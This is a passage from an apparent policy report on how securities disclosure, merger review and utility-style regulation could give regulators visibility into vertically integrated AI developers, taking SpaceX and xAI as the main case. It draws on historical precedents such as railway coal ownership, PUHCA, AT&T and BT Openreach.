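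SpaceX's draft gave a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which the company later removed. Outsiders still found the figure because the draft also became public before the offering. But SpaceX has no duty to update it, so nobody can use it to follow the cost of later clusters. The reason for the removal is unknown. SpaceX may have wanted to keep the number from competitors, or the SEC staff may have asked for evidence behind it.

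The figure was also easy to misread, which is a respectable reason to remove it. Morningstar compared it with Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month and concluded that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month. At the rate it implied, the first two clusters at Colossus II would have cost about $1.2 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per gigawatt, which includes chips, puts them at about $16 billion, more than a year of Anthropic's payments.

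### What controlled-company status waives

Stock exchanges add their own rules, mostly about the board of directors. Nasdaq, where SpaceX is listed, normally requires that most directors be independent and that independent directors oversee executive pay and nominations. It exempts a *controlled company*, one in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. SpaceX reported that Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the offering, and said it would use some of the exemptions. It planned to put Gracias on the committee that handles pay and nominations, although the board does not classify him as independent.

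Being a controlled company does not exempt SpaceX from any of the SEC's disclosure duties. SpaceX must still have an independent audit committee, which matters more here because that committee reviews dealings with Tesla, Valor and other insiders.

"Independent" has a narrow meaning in these rules. SpaceX's board counts Donald Harrison, a senior Google executive, as independent. It considered payments between Google and SpaceX over the previous three financial years, which ended before Google began renting chips from SpaceX.

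Musk's control limits what shareholders can do with anything they learn. Only a majority vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he held 93.6% of them before the offering. An unhappy shareholder can sell, sue within the limits SpaceX has set, or complain to the SEC. The SEC can delay a share offering and punish false statements, but it cannot stop a training run.

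### Do companies hide things in their segments?

American companies once reported segments by industry and could define an industry very broadly. In 1997 the Financial Accounting Standards Board required them to base segments on their internal organization instead. Don Herrmann and Wayne Thomas compared the reports of 100 large companies before and after the change and found that more than two-thirds had redefined their segments.

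Companies had to restate the previous year's figures under the new standard, so Berger and Hann (2003) could compare two versions of the same year. The restated versions had more segments and more detail, and showed that some companies were more diversified than they had appeared. Analysts and the market already knew part of this, so they gained some new information, but less than the amount of added disclosure would suggest.

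That comparison can't show what companies continued to leave out. Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011), in *Discretionary disclosure in financial reporting*, got closer by using confidential plant-level data that companies had given to the US Census Bureau. They grouped each company's plants by narrow industry into "pseudo-segments" and checked whether each one appeared as a segment in the published accounts or disappeared into a larger one. The 2009 working paper of the same title describes this method.

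Companies were less likely to report a pseudo-segment separately when competitors could have used the information. Companies that reported several segments were also less likely to do so when separate figures might have exposed managers to criticism, but the researchers found no evidence of this motive in companies that reported only one. The results fit the suspicion that companies use their discretion to avoid disclosures that would hurt them. They don't prove concealment in any particular case, because management may never have run those plants as a separate business.

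In theory, investors may assume the worst about a company that stays silent, so companies with decent news publish it, and then those with slightly worse news do too. Economists call this "unraveling". *Discretionary Disclosure of Proprietary Information in a Multisegment Firm* finds that when a company has several segments, unraveling applies to the company's total but not necessarily to each segment. A company that would rather withhold information can publish the total and combine the details of its segments if they are similar enough.

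SpaceX has both motives for merging details. Its AI segment rents chips to competitors and also develops Grok, which may or may not be worth what it costs. According to EconoTimes, the company divided the segment's third-quarter revenue into advertising ($538 million) and "solutions and infrastructure" ($7.0 billion). The second category seems to combine chip rental with sales of Grok and of Cursor, which SpaceX had acquired by then. As a result, investors can't tell whether Grok makes money, and regulators can't tell how much computing SpaceX keeps for itself.

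### Minerals, climate and a possible AI rule

Governments have tried to use securities filings for purposes other than protecting investors. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make listed companies investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbors, where armed groups were profiting from mines. Companies had to ask their suppliers where the metals came from, look further if the answers pointed to the region, and publish the results. AI chips and servers contain these metals, so the rule covers their manufacturers.

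The SEC's 2012 rule also required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". Manufacturers sued, and in 2014 a federal appeals court struck down that requirement as compelled speech, objecting that the label made a company confess to moral responsibility for the war. The court confirmed its decision in 2015 but left the rest of the rule in place. The rest didn't work especially well, as about two-thirds of companies could not determine where their minerals came from in the first year of reports.

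The climate rule did worse and never took effect. Adopted by the SEC in March 2024, it would have required listed companies to report material climate risks, and the larger ones to report material greenhouse gas emissions. States and business groups argued in court that the SEC had no authority to require this. The SEC suspended the rule within a month and, under new leadership, stopped defending it in March 2025.

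An SEC rule on AI would need a clear order from Congress. The minerals rule had one, while the climate rule relied on the SEC's general powers and lost the agency's support when its leadership changed. The AI rule should also require companies to report quantities, such as chip-hours or training runs above a threshold, because requiring a company to call its own model "unsafe" would invite the free-speech objection that defeated the minerals label. The manufacturers in that case did not challenge the factual reporting on free-speech grounds, so a requirement to report numbers would be easier to defend under that precedent. A company might still argue that the numbers are trade secrets.

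The climate rule's reliance on materiality is also worth avoiding. If companies had to report only "material" training runs, SpaceX could leave out the $365 million run described above, whereas a fixed threshold in FLOP would require SpaceX to report it.

In one respect, an integrated developer could comply with such a rule more easily than a phone manufacturer could comply with the minerals rule. Companies struggled with the minerals rule because they had to trace metal through long chains of smelters and traders. A developer that runs its own chips can check its own logs to see how long they ran.

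### The SEC's proposals of 2026

But on May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. Brady, Breheny and colleagues say in *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* that this would be the biggest change to regular reporting since 1970. A company would choose each year by ticking a box on its annual report. The comment period ended on July 6.

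SpaceX's AI spending doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. Under half-yearly reporting, outsiders would have seen one figure of $23.5 billion in August and could not have noticed the jump. Companies would still have to announce major events promptly, and many would probably keep publishing quarterly results because investors expect them. But they could choose what to include in those voluntary results.

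In September the SEC moved to remove the rules that let shareholders put their own proposals to a vote of all investors (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*). Some shareholders have used these rules to ask companies about AI. In 2024 more than a third of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a request for a report on the company's use of AI. At SpaceX such a proposal could not pass without Musk's support, though a large vote from other shareholders might embarrass the company into answering.

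The third proposal, on executive pay, came on November 13. It would usually require pay details for only the chief executive and the chief financial officer, while the current rule typically covers five or more executives (SEC, 2026). The pay of SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, would probably no longer appear. She received $85.8 million in 2025, far more than the other two executives in the prospectus.

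One stock award would give Musk about 302 million SpaceX shares if the company reaches certain market values and completes data centers away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. That is almost 60,000 times what SpaceX had on the ground in September. At the June offering price of $135 a share, the award would be worth about $41 billion. It gives Musk a personal reason to pursue orbital data centers even if other investments would pay better.

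In the November announcement, SEC chairman Paul Atkins mentioned "other previously proposed actions" as part of the same program, which suggests the earlier changes were still proposals. He wants disclosure "rooted in materiality" and fewer burdens on companies that go public. A developer's duties under securities law are therefore more likely to shrink than to expand to cover safety.

### Developers that stay private

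A company that never offers shares to the public can avoid most of these duties. It can raise billions of dollars from funds and wealthy investors and tell only them how it is doing. It has to start reporting if at least 2,000 people hold its shares, or if at least 500 of its shareholders don't qualify as wealthy or professional investors. But employees who received shares as pay generally don't count, and an investment fund usually counts as one holder however many people invest in it. SpaceX stayed private for 24 years under rules like these.

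The ban on fraud still applies when a private company sells shares, so its investors can sue if it lies to them, but the public may never learn what the company told them.

Outsiders can learn a little about a private developer from its listed suppliers and customers. Before xAI belonged to a listed company, Tesla had to disclose its sales to xAI, but only because Musk had an interest in both. Nvidia can sell a private developer a billion dollars' worth of chips without naming the buyer. A developer that builds more of its own equipment also has fewer listed suppliers that might mention it in their accounts.

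## Using merger review and competition investigations

A developer that stays private can keep its accounts from the public but not from competition authorities, which can demand contracts, emails and internal forecasts from any company. The main American authorities, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, can learn far more about a developer than investors can, but the law usually stops them from sharing what they learn.

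### What an authority can demand

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before a large merger and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The 2026 threshold is $133.9 million. The filing includes studies that senior managers used to judge how the deal would affect competition. If these studies raise concerns, the agencies send a "second request" for more documents, sometimes millions. The companies can't complete the deal until they have supplied the documents and waited again.

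An authority that suspects a company of breaking competition law can demand documents even when there is no merger to review. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a market study, even if it does not suspect any wrongdoing. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority have similar powers.

| Power | What sets it off | What the authority gets | When |
|---|---|---|---|
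| Merger notice | A deal above the threshold | Terms, basic figures, managers' studies of the deal | Usually at least 30 days before completion |
| Second request | Doubts about a notified deal | Emails, forecasts, customer data, testimony | Before completion, over several months |
| Investigation | A suspected violation | Documents and testimony | Usually after the conduct |
| Market study | The authority's own choice | Contracts, answers to set questions | Often a year or more before a report |

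The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act keeps merger filings almost entirely secret. It exempts them from freedom-of-information requests and lets antitrust agencies reveal them only to Congress or in legal proceedings. In 1985 two federal appeals courts held that even state attorneys general, who enforce competition law themselves, had no right to see the filings. States now usually ask the merging companies for permission to see them.

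The FTC can share material from other investigations with law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. That would probably not help the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, because it doesn't enforce any law. The European Commission reviews large mergers and, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. But EU merger rules let officials use what they collect only for the merger case, so an official who found an undeclared training run could not simply send the file to the AI Office.

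### What the FTC published about AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC used its market-study power to order Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff published a report a year later.

The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers, which had agreed to spend much of it on the investors' cloud services. In return, the cloud companies received rights to a share of revenue or profits, a say in some decisions and, in some cases, exclusivity. They could also get sensitive technical and business information that the developers kept from others. A regulator with the power to demand information may therefore learn much more from a cloud provider that is also a partner than from an ordinary one, which rarely sees a customer's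 code or data.

The FTC's study shows that information that companies are compelled to provide can reach the public, but it took a year. By comparison, SpaceX's computing capacity grew by 70% in six months of 2026. The FTC asked about contracts, strategy and competition, not about whether a model was dangerous.

The study relied on contracts between separate companies, but SpaceX supplies Grok with chips internally, so there is no contract to examine. The FTC could still order SpaceX to explain how it divides its chips between Grok and its tenants, and SpaceX would break the law if it lied.

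### Growth that needs no notice

Merger review covers purchases of companies and some of their assets. A developer that builds its own data center mostly buys chips, turbines and construction work, which it can generally do without notifying the antitrust agencies. SpaceX's AI business spent $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 120 times the threshold for reporting a merger, and it could have put all of that into new sites without telling either agency.

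Some acquisitions also escape review. Blankertz and colleagues found that the European Commission had reviewed only four of Google's acquisitions since 2004, out of more than 250 they counted. It never reviewed the 2014 purchase of DeepMind, the London laboratory that went on to develop Google's Gemini models. The EU's thresholds depend on turnover, and a young research laboratory may have hardly any. The American threshold depends mainly on the value of the deal, so it should cover more purchases of start-ups.

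Partnerships may not count as mergers. Britain's competition authority spent more than a year examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding in March 2025 that it had no power to review it, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it.

#### Was the SpaceX and xAI merger exempt?

American rules exempt a merger from notification if the same person holds at least half of the voting shares in both companies. FTC staff have agreed, for example, that a company did not have to file when it bought another with the same controlling owner. The exemption makes sense for competition because two companies controlled by one person are unlikely to compete hard with each other.

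Neither SpaceX nor xAI has confirmed whether it notified regulators of their merger. In *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line*, the lawyer Meetesh Patel (2026) suggested that they may have relied on this exemption, and they probably did. By Patel's figures, Musk had 79% of the votes in SpaceX. His share of the votes in xAI is not public, but SpaceX says in its accounts that the two companies were under common control. American accountants generally use that label only if the same person or group holds more than half of the votes in each company.

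FTC records are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) lists Tesla, three Valor funds and two other investors as buyers in March, with Musk as the other party. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026), Tesla was exchanging its xAI investment for SpaceX shares. Bloomberg describes Musk as the seller, but the shares more likely came from SpaceX, because the FTC lists whoever ultimately controls a company.

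If the merger was exempt, the FTC reviewed Tesla's purchase of less than 1% of SpaceX but not the trillion-dollar deal that led to it. The merger's absence from the March list doesn't show whether it was exempt, because the list covers only deals that the agencies cleared early that month.

That exemption does not apply when Musk buys from unrelated sellers. PYMNTS's *FTC Clears Elon Musk’s Acquisition of AI Networking Startup Mesh* (2026) reports that in June the FTC reviewed his purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies, a much smaller deal.

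Patel points out that the agencies can still challenge an exempt merger if it harms competition, but they would have to start without a filing, after the companies had combined. In 2020 the FTC sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had allowed in 2012 and 2014. The FTC lost at trial in November 2025.

### The merger with Tesla

Musk also runs Tesla, but he owned only about 20% of it in November 2025, so the exemption would not have covered the merger that Tesla and SpaceX explored in late 2026. Running a company is not enough to qualify. FTC staff (2021) refused the exemption to an owner who could appoint at least half of a company's directors but held less than half of its voting shares. The FTC (2012) had also refused it for a company in which the buyer held about 40%.

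In September 2026 someone asked Musk why Tesla and SpaceX were still separate companies, and he replied "great question". Stanciuc (2026) noted that a merger would very likely need the European Commission's approval (*Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies*). In October Musk called a merger a "good idea". SpaceX then confirmed that a committee of its board was evaluating one, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*.

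That week, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026) cited a former Justice Department official who considered the antitrust risks real. The official added that regulators tend to see vertical mergers as good for competition because such mergers can make supply chains more efficient. For example, SpaceX might get Tesla's Megapack batteries more cheaply and quickly if it owned Tesla, but Tesla might then make competing data center builders wait for theirs.

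Other governments could have intervened too. *Texas’ Next Attorney General Vows “Tremendous Scrutiny” of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a 1983 state law that could have let Texas slow the deal. *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* (Dina, 2026) reports that the EU and China would have to approve the merger, and that SpaceX's work for the US military might worry Beijing. Chinese officials might therefore have been able to question SpaceX about its business while American officials responsible for AI safety had no right to see the American filing.

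The talks ended in December without an agreement. If the companies try again, American competition officials will probably get one unusually good look at SpaceX's internal plans. After a merger, the officials would need a new reason to ask how the two businesses dealt with each other.

### Why vertical mergers usually pass

Suppose a company makes a chip for $20 and sells it to a cloud provider, which rents it to a customer. At a rental price of $80, the provider finds 20 customers, and each dollar off the price brings in one more. The chip maker profits most by charging the provider $60, and the provider then profits most by charging customers $80. Together the two companies make a profit of $1,200.

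If they merge, they no longer add two separate profit margins. The merged company does best by charging $60, which brings in 40 customers and a profit of $1,600. Customers pay less and the company earns more, which is the main economic argument for vertical mergers.

The main argument against these mergers is that the merged company may stop supplying its rivals, or supply them badly. Suppose it earns $40 on each chip it sells to a competing cloud provider and $100 on each customer of its own. If it cuts the competitor off and 30% of the competitor's customers switch to it, it gains $30 for every $40 it gives up, so it should keep selling. If half of them switch, it gains $50 for every $40 and has a reason to stop selling.

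Patel sees this risk with orbital data centers. If other developers came to depend on SpaceX's, the company could serve Grok first or give rival developers worse terms. He also expects courts to be reluctant to block a merger over its effect on a market that does not yet exist.

Critics think authorities accept reassuring predictions too easily. Blankertz and colleagues examine Google's purchase of the advertising technology company DoubleClick, which the FTC approved in 2007 and the European Commission in 2008. Economists linked to the FTC said they would expect Google to extend its power from one market into the other only if five conditions all held. The Commission concluded that Google was unlikely to shut out rivals.

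Google later combined DoubleClick's services with its own, and in April 2025 an American court found that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the advertising technology market. Rivals had warned the authorities about this merger, so the mistake was not due to a lack of information, though one case can't show how often authorities misjudge vertical mergers.

#### Models of AI markets

Recent economic models suggest that vertical integration in AI can help or hurt customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer that licenses its model to an app company, and a second developer that enters later with a competing model. The app company gets better at adapting the first model as it gains experience.

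If the first developer and the app company merge, the licence fee between them disappears and they put more work into adapting the model. But the merger also commits them to that model, even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that customers gain from the merger if experience with a particular model is valuable enough, and may lose if it isn't.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, studies a provider that sells access to its AI model and also has an app of its own. The provider can give competing apps slower responses or fewer features without raising the price. In simplified form, this is profitable when:

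extra profit from customers who switch to the provider's app > access fees lost because rivals leave

A provider has more incentive to discriminate when model quality matters more to users or its own app is more profitable, and less when access fees are high or rivals leave readily. Besanson assumes a single provider, so the result applies best to apps that can't easily switch. He acknowledges that software for dividing requests among several providers would weaken the incentive.

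*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) examines which policies help consumers when two competing companies adapt the same provider's model. Encouraging the two to compete on quality always helps, but encouraging price competition helps only when computing or data preparation is expensive. The analysis doesn't include a merger.

All three models measure outcomes such as profits and benefits to consumers, but none includes a regulator who needs to know what the companies are doing. In the chip example, the merger benefits customers and owners, but it also ends the sale between two independent companies and the invoice for it. A competition authority could approve that merger for good reasons and leave a safety regulator with less evidence.

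### Remedies that need a monitor

An authority can also allow a vertical merger on conditions instead of blocking it or splitting up the company. The company promises to treat its rivals fairly, often in a court order called a *consent decree*, and someone checks that it does.

When Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their government launch businesses as United Launch Alliance in 2006, the FTC required the new company to work with competing satellite makers on equal terms and to keep those companies' secrets from Boeing's and Lockheed Martin's own satellite businesses. The Defense Department appointed a compliance officer. Starcloud would benefit from similar protection, since it has to give SpaceX details of satellites that will compete with Starmind. But the FTC could impose its conditions because Boeing and Lockheed Martin needed approval to combine. SpaceX built its launch business itself,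 so there was no merger to review.

#### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

In 2010 the Justice Department let Live Nation, the largest American concert promoter, merge with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller. For ten years, a consent decree barred the merged company from punishing venues that chose another ticket seller, for example by withholding concerts. But Live Nation could still take a concert elsewhere for ordinary business reasons, so a venue that lost one would struggle to prove that it was being punished. A venue that complained also risked losing more concerts.

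In 2019 the department accused Live Nation of repeatedly violating the decree, which the company denied. The two sides agreed to extend it to the end of 2025, with clearer wording, an independent monitor and a penalty of $1 million for each violation. In May 2024 the department, which evidently no longer believed that monitoring was enough, sued with a large group of states to break the company up.

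#### Microsoft

Microsoft's consent decree had a better result, although it came from a monopoly case rather than a merger. From 2002, Microsoft had to document how Windows communicates with server computers, so that other companies' server software could work with it. A committee of three experts checked that Microsoft complied. It had access to Microsoft's source code and employees and could hire its own engineers, all at Microsoft's expense.

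The engineers tested the documentation and found many errors. Microsoft had to rewrite much of it, and the court extended the five-year decree until May 2011. The Justice Department then called the decree a success and credited it with helping cloud services and mobile devices develop. The department was judging its own settlement, and smartphones might have weakened Windows anyway. Still, the committee found faults that outsiders could not easily have documented and got Microsoft to fix them.

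| What the monitor needs | Live Nation from 2010 | Live Nation from 2020 | Microsoft, 2002 to 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Documents and interviews on request | The same, plus an independent monitor | Source code, employees and documents |
| Staff | Government lawyers | The monitor and an internal compliance officer | Three experts and their engineers |
| A measurable duty | No retaliation against venues | The same, more clearly worded | Documentation that other companies could use |
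| A penalty | Contempt of court | $1 million per violation | A longer decree or contempt of court |

Microsoft's duty was much easier to check than Live Nation's, because an engineer could follow the documentation and see whether the software worked. A monitor at Live Nation had to find out why someone had moved a concert. Live Nation's penalty of $1 million per violation was also small for a company with more than $20 billion in annual revenue.

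#### What a decree for SpaceX could require

If SpaceX needed approval for a merger, an authority could ask it to treat the developers that rent its chips fairly. A promise not to favor Grok would be about as hard to enforce as Live Nation's promise not to retaliate. A better condition would require SpaceX to provide every chip a tenant has paid for, at the agreed speed, and to give the same notice before any interruption. Engineers could then compare SpaceX's logs with the contracts, but they would need direct access to the system that assigns work to chips. The penalty would also have to be large enough to matter compared with the $15 billion a year that Anthropic pays at the full rate.

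To check whether SpaceX was giving tenants their share, the monitor would probably have to see how many chips Grok was using. The monitor would normally report this only to the competition authority and the court, but the authority could ask SpaceX to agree in the decree to let a safety regulator receive monthly totals of chip-hours too. A company waiting for approval of a large merger would have a strong reason to accept.

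## Separate accounts and separate companies: railways, electricity and telephones

Competition officials can set conditions only when a merger comes up, but the agencies that regulated railways, electricity and telephones had lasting powers over whole industries. They still had trouble with companies that bought from themselves. Over about a century, their remedies ranged from inspecting companies' books to breaking the companies up.

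### The price a company charges itself

A utility regulator normally sets prices that cover the utility's costs plus a fair return on its investments. Suppose a utility buys equipment for $130 from an affiliate, a company with the same owner, when any independent supplier would sell it for $100. The regulator lets the utility recover the cost from customers over ten years, with an 8% annual return on the part not yet recovered.

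At a price of $100, customers would pay $144 in total, because the returns add $44. At $130, they would pay about $187. The utility's accounts look normal, since it earns the same 8% as on any other investment. But its owner collects an extra $30 at once through the affiliate, whose profits the regulator doesn't control, and another $13 in returns over the ten years.

The regulator needs an arm's-length price to spot the overcharge. The regulator has one if the affiliate sells the same equipment to other utilities, but not if the affiliate makes the equipment only for its owner.

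The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (1984) listed this way of evading price regulation among the possible harms of vertical mergers. The department warned that after such a merger the utility would be "selling to itself" and that regulators "may have great difficulty in policing these practices". In extreme cases, a utility might take over a whole supply market, leaving no outside sales for comparison. The department also accepted that such mergers could bring real savings. It withdrew the guidelines in 2020, and the current 2023 guidelines mention the problem only briefly.

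### Railways and their coal mines

In the early twentieth century, the railways that served the hard-coal region of Pennsylvania also owned most of its mines. If a railway charged $2 a ton to carry coal when the trip cost it $1, the extra dollar its own mine paid went back to the same owner, while an independent mine lost that dollar. A railway could therefore reduce independent mines' profits while charging everyone the same published rate.

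A railway that sold coal could also hide a freight discount in the price of the coal. The Chesapeake & Ohio agreed to sell coal to another railway, the New Haven, for less than the cost of the coal at the mine plus the published freight rate. In 1906 the Supreme Court treated this as an illegal discount. Officials could calculate the discount because the buyer was an outside company and the contract stated the price.

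Later that year Congress banned railways from carrying goods across state lines if they had produced or owned the goods, or had "any interest, direct or indirect" in them. The ban exempted timber and the railways' own supplies.

The government sued six railways, and in 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court told the lower court to enforce the ban, but interpreted it narrowly. A railway could still carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal before the trip began. It could also carry coal owned by a mining company in which it held shares, if it had set up that company in good faith.

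One of the six, the Delaware, Lackawanna and Western, created a coal company with $6.8 million in capital and sold it coal at the mouth of the mine. The coal still traveled on the same trains to the same customers, but the coal company now legally owned it.

The U.S. Supreme Court became stricter in 1911, when it ruled that a railway broke the ban if it used its shares in a mining company to run that company as part of itself. *Out of Coal Trade*, a newspaper article on the ruling, reports that officials predicted railways would have to leave the coal business. In 1915 the Court struck down the Lackawanna's arrangement, under which the coal company had to buy all its coal from the railway. The Court said a real buyer would have been "free to extend its business elsewhere". It did not order the Reading, one of the largest coal railways, to separate from its mines until 1920, fourteen years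 after Congress passed the ban.

The Court also never closed a gap in the ban, which covered what a railway owned but not what its parent company owned. In 1936 the Court let a railway owned by U.S. Steel carry goods for U.S. Steel's other subsidiaries. A similar rule for AI would have to apply to all companies under common control. Otherwise a parent company could put the data centers in one subsidiary and the model in another.

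### Electricity holding companies

By the early 1930s, 16 groups produced about three-quarters of the electricity from private American utilities. Each group had a holding company at the top, which existed mainly to own shares in other companies.

Holding companies let investors control large businesses with very little money. Suppose voting shares make up a fifth of each company's capital, and half of those shares are enough for control. An investor can then control a company by providing a tenth of its capital. In a three-layer pyramid, an investor can control the company at the bottom with a thousandth of its capital. In 1931, shareholders with less than 1% of the assets controlled each of five large groups.

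The FTC investigated the industry from 1928 to 1935 at the Senate's request and published 101 volumes. The SEC staff report *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995) summarizes the findings. Holding companies sold engineering, construction and management services to their own utilities, sometimes at a profit of 50% to more than 300% of cost, compared with the 30% markup in the example above. The 151 companies the FTC studied had also raised the stated value of their assets by $1.4 billion, partly by selling property to their own subsidiaries for more than it was worth.

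State regulators could do little about holding companies that operated in several states, and courts often struck down state attempts to regulate business. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act (PUHCA) and put the SEC in charge of it. Under the act, companies in a group could not charge the group's utilities more than cost for services. Holding companies could not borrow from their utilities, and they needed the SEC's approval to issue shares or buy other businesses.

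The most controversial provision, which opponents called the "death sentence", generally limited each holding company to one connected system in one region. Unrelated businesses had to go. Melnyk and Lamb (2006), in *PUHCA's Gone*, report how far the SEC had cut the industry back after 20 years:

| | Before | By 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered holding companies | 214 | 25 |
| Utilities they controlled | 922 | 171 |
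| Other businesses they controlled | 1,054 | 137 |

This is probably the clearest success of the four cases, at least if the aim was to simplify the industry. It shows that an agency with a strong mandate can break up complicated corporate groups, but not how much customers saved.

Companies looked for ways around PUHCA too. The act generally applied to anyone who owned at least 10% of a utility's voting shares. In 2000 Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, bought most of the equity in the utility group MidAmerican but took less than 10% of the votes. It converted its other shares into voting shares the day after PUHCA's repeal took effect. In 2005 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that over two decades SEC staff had let investors acquire more and more rights to approve or block utilities' decisions without registering as holding companies.

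#### From limits on ownership to access to books

The SEC first asked Congress to repeal PUHCA in the early 1980s. It thought ordinary securities law protected investors by then and the act's restrictions kept companies from growing and saving money. In 1995 its staff still saw one important use for the act, letting officials inspect the books of groups that operated in several states. They thought earlier attempts at repeal had failed largely because no one had offered Congress a replacement for these inspections. They proposed dropping the limits on ownership but keeping federal audits, access to books and supervision of deals between companies in the same group.

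Congress took much the same route in 2005, when it repealed the 1935 law on utility holding companies. The repeal took effect in February 2006, and FERC and state regulators gained access to holding companies' records where they needed them to set rates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* notes that the SEC lost its role in utility mergers while FERC's role grew.

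Melnyk and Lamb report that SEC inspectors identified about $458 million in savings for customers between 1999 and 2004, of which $330 million came from one misallocated tax benefit. But GAO doubted that customers had received the full amount, because the SEC did not communicate its recommendations effectively to the state regulators who set rates.

### AT&T

Until 1984, AT&T owned 22 local telephone companies, the main American long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric and a research center, Bell Laboratories. The local companies bought much of their equipment from Western Electric. In the antitrust case that led to AT&T's break-up, the government presented evidence that AT&T made them buy from Western Electric even when other manufacturers offered better or cheaper products.

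From the 1970s, telephone companies also wanted to sell computer services such as voice mail, which the FCC did not regulate. The FCC worried that they would charge some of the costs of these services to ordinary telephone customers, a practice known as *cross-subsidy*. In 1980 it decided that AT&T could offer such services only through a separate subsidiary with its own accounts, officers, staff and computers. Other telephone companies only had to keep separate books (GAO 1983). The FCC thought a subsidiary would be easier to police.

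#### The break-up

The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974, and an eleven-month trial began in January 1981 (*United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1991). AT&T settled in January 1982 and agreed to give up its local companies.

Judge Harold Greene had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. Two former heads of the FCC bureau that regulated AT&T had testified that the agency had never been able to enforce the law effectively against the company, partly because it lacked staff and money and struggled to get information from AT&T. Greene considered a detailed court order instead, but thought that supervising it would require a vast staff and that a court would do no better than the FCC.

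Under the settlement, the local companies could not sell long-distance calls or make equipment, so they no longer gained by overpaying Western Electric or giving AT&T's competitors poor connections. Greene preferred this to relying on officials to detect each abuse.

He also considered separating Western Electric and Bell Laboratories from AT&T, but found merit in AT&T's argument that researchers did better work when they belonged to the same company as the factory and the network. The break-up he approved left both with AT&T.

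AT&T gave up the local companies on January 1, 1984, more than nine years after the government sued. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% that year to less than half by the late 1990s. *A Lesson From the Landmark AT&T Breakup* (Kramer, 2022) argues that this result required both a specialist regulator and antitrust enforcers. That seems right, because a break-up removes the motive to treat competitors badly, but someone must still set the rules for connecting their networks.

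#### Back to accounting

The FCC soon began to drop its requirement for separate subsidiaries. Baumol and Willig, two economists who consulted for AT&T, complained that the rules forced the company to provide computer services from separate buildings on separate machines. In September 1985 the FCC let AT&T recombine its long-distance and equipment businesses, which AT&T expected to save it more than $1 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Allowed to Link Service and Equipment*. In 1986 the FCC decided to let telephone companies offer computer services without a separate subsidiary if they followed detailed rules for dividing their costs.

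Dividing shared costs between services is hard. Suppose a telephone exchange costs $100 and handles both ordinary calls and voice mail. An exchange just for calls would cost $90, and one just for voice mail would cost $40. The Justice Department proposed that each service's share should be no more than it would cost on its own, and no less than it adds to the total. Voice mail's share could then be anything from $10 to $40 without counting as subsidized. A company that wanted to sell cheap voice mail would choose $10 and charge the other $90 to telephone customers.

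GAO's *Controlling Cross-Subsidy Between Regulated and Competitive Services* (1987) concludes that such choices are unavoidably subjective, so the FCC had to check them itself. But the FCC had too few people. According to GAO's *FCC's Oversight Efforts to Control Cross-Subsidization* (1993), 14 auditors were responsible for 297 parts of the companies' accounts. They could check each part about once every 18 years, but the FCC could not impose penalties for anything more than five years old.

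Large telephone companies also had to hire accounting firms to audit how they divided their costs. The FCC reviewed 17 of these audits and found at least one problem in 15 of them. Its own auditors, who visited the companies, found more than $300 million in misallocated costs that the hired firms had missed. By one estimate, 46 auditors could have checked the most important areas every five years. The FCC asked for 21 more for 1992, but the White House budget office cut the request to three and the FCC got none, even though fees from telephone companies would have covered most of the cost.

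In 1990 a federal appeals court overturned the FCC's switch from requiring separate subsidiaries to relying on accounting rules, because the FCC had not justified it well enough. But the FCC let AT&T keep its operations combined for the time being, saying that separating them again would be seriously disruptive. Once officials let a company integrate, they may not be able to reverse the decision easily, even after a court overturns it.

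### British Telecom

Britain dealt with a similar problem without changing who owned the network. British Telecom (BT) owned nearly all the local telephone lines, and broadband companies that competed with BT for customers had to rent the lines from it. In 2005 BT promised the regulator, Ofcom, that it would run the lines through a new division called Openreach. In return, Ofcom did not refer the company for a competition investigation that could have led to a break-up.

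This arrangement is called *functional separation*. Openreach remained part of BT but had its own management, offices and bonuses. It had to offer BT's competitors the same products as BT's own retail business, at the same prices and through the same ordering systems, so each sale to BT could be compared with a sale to a competitor. A committee with a majority of independent members checked that BT kept its promises.

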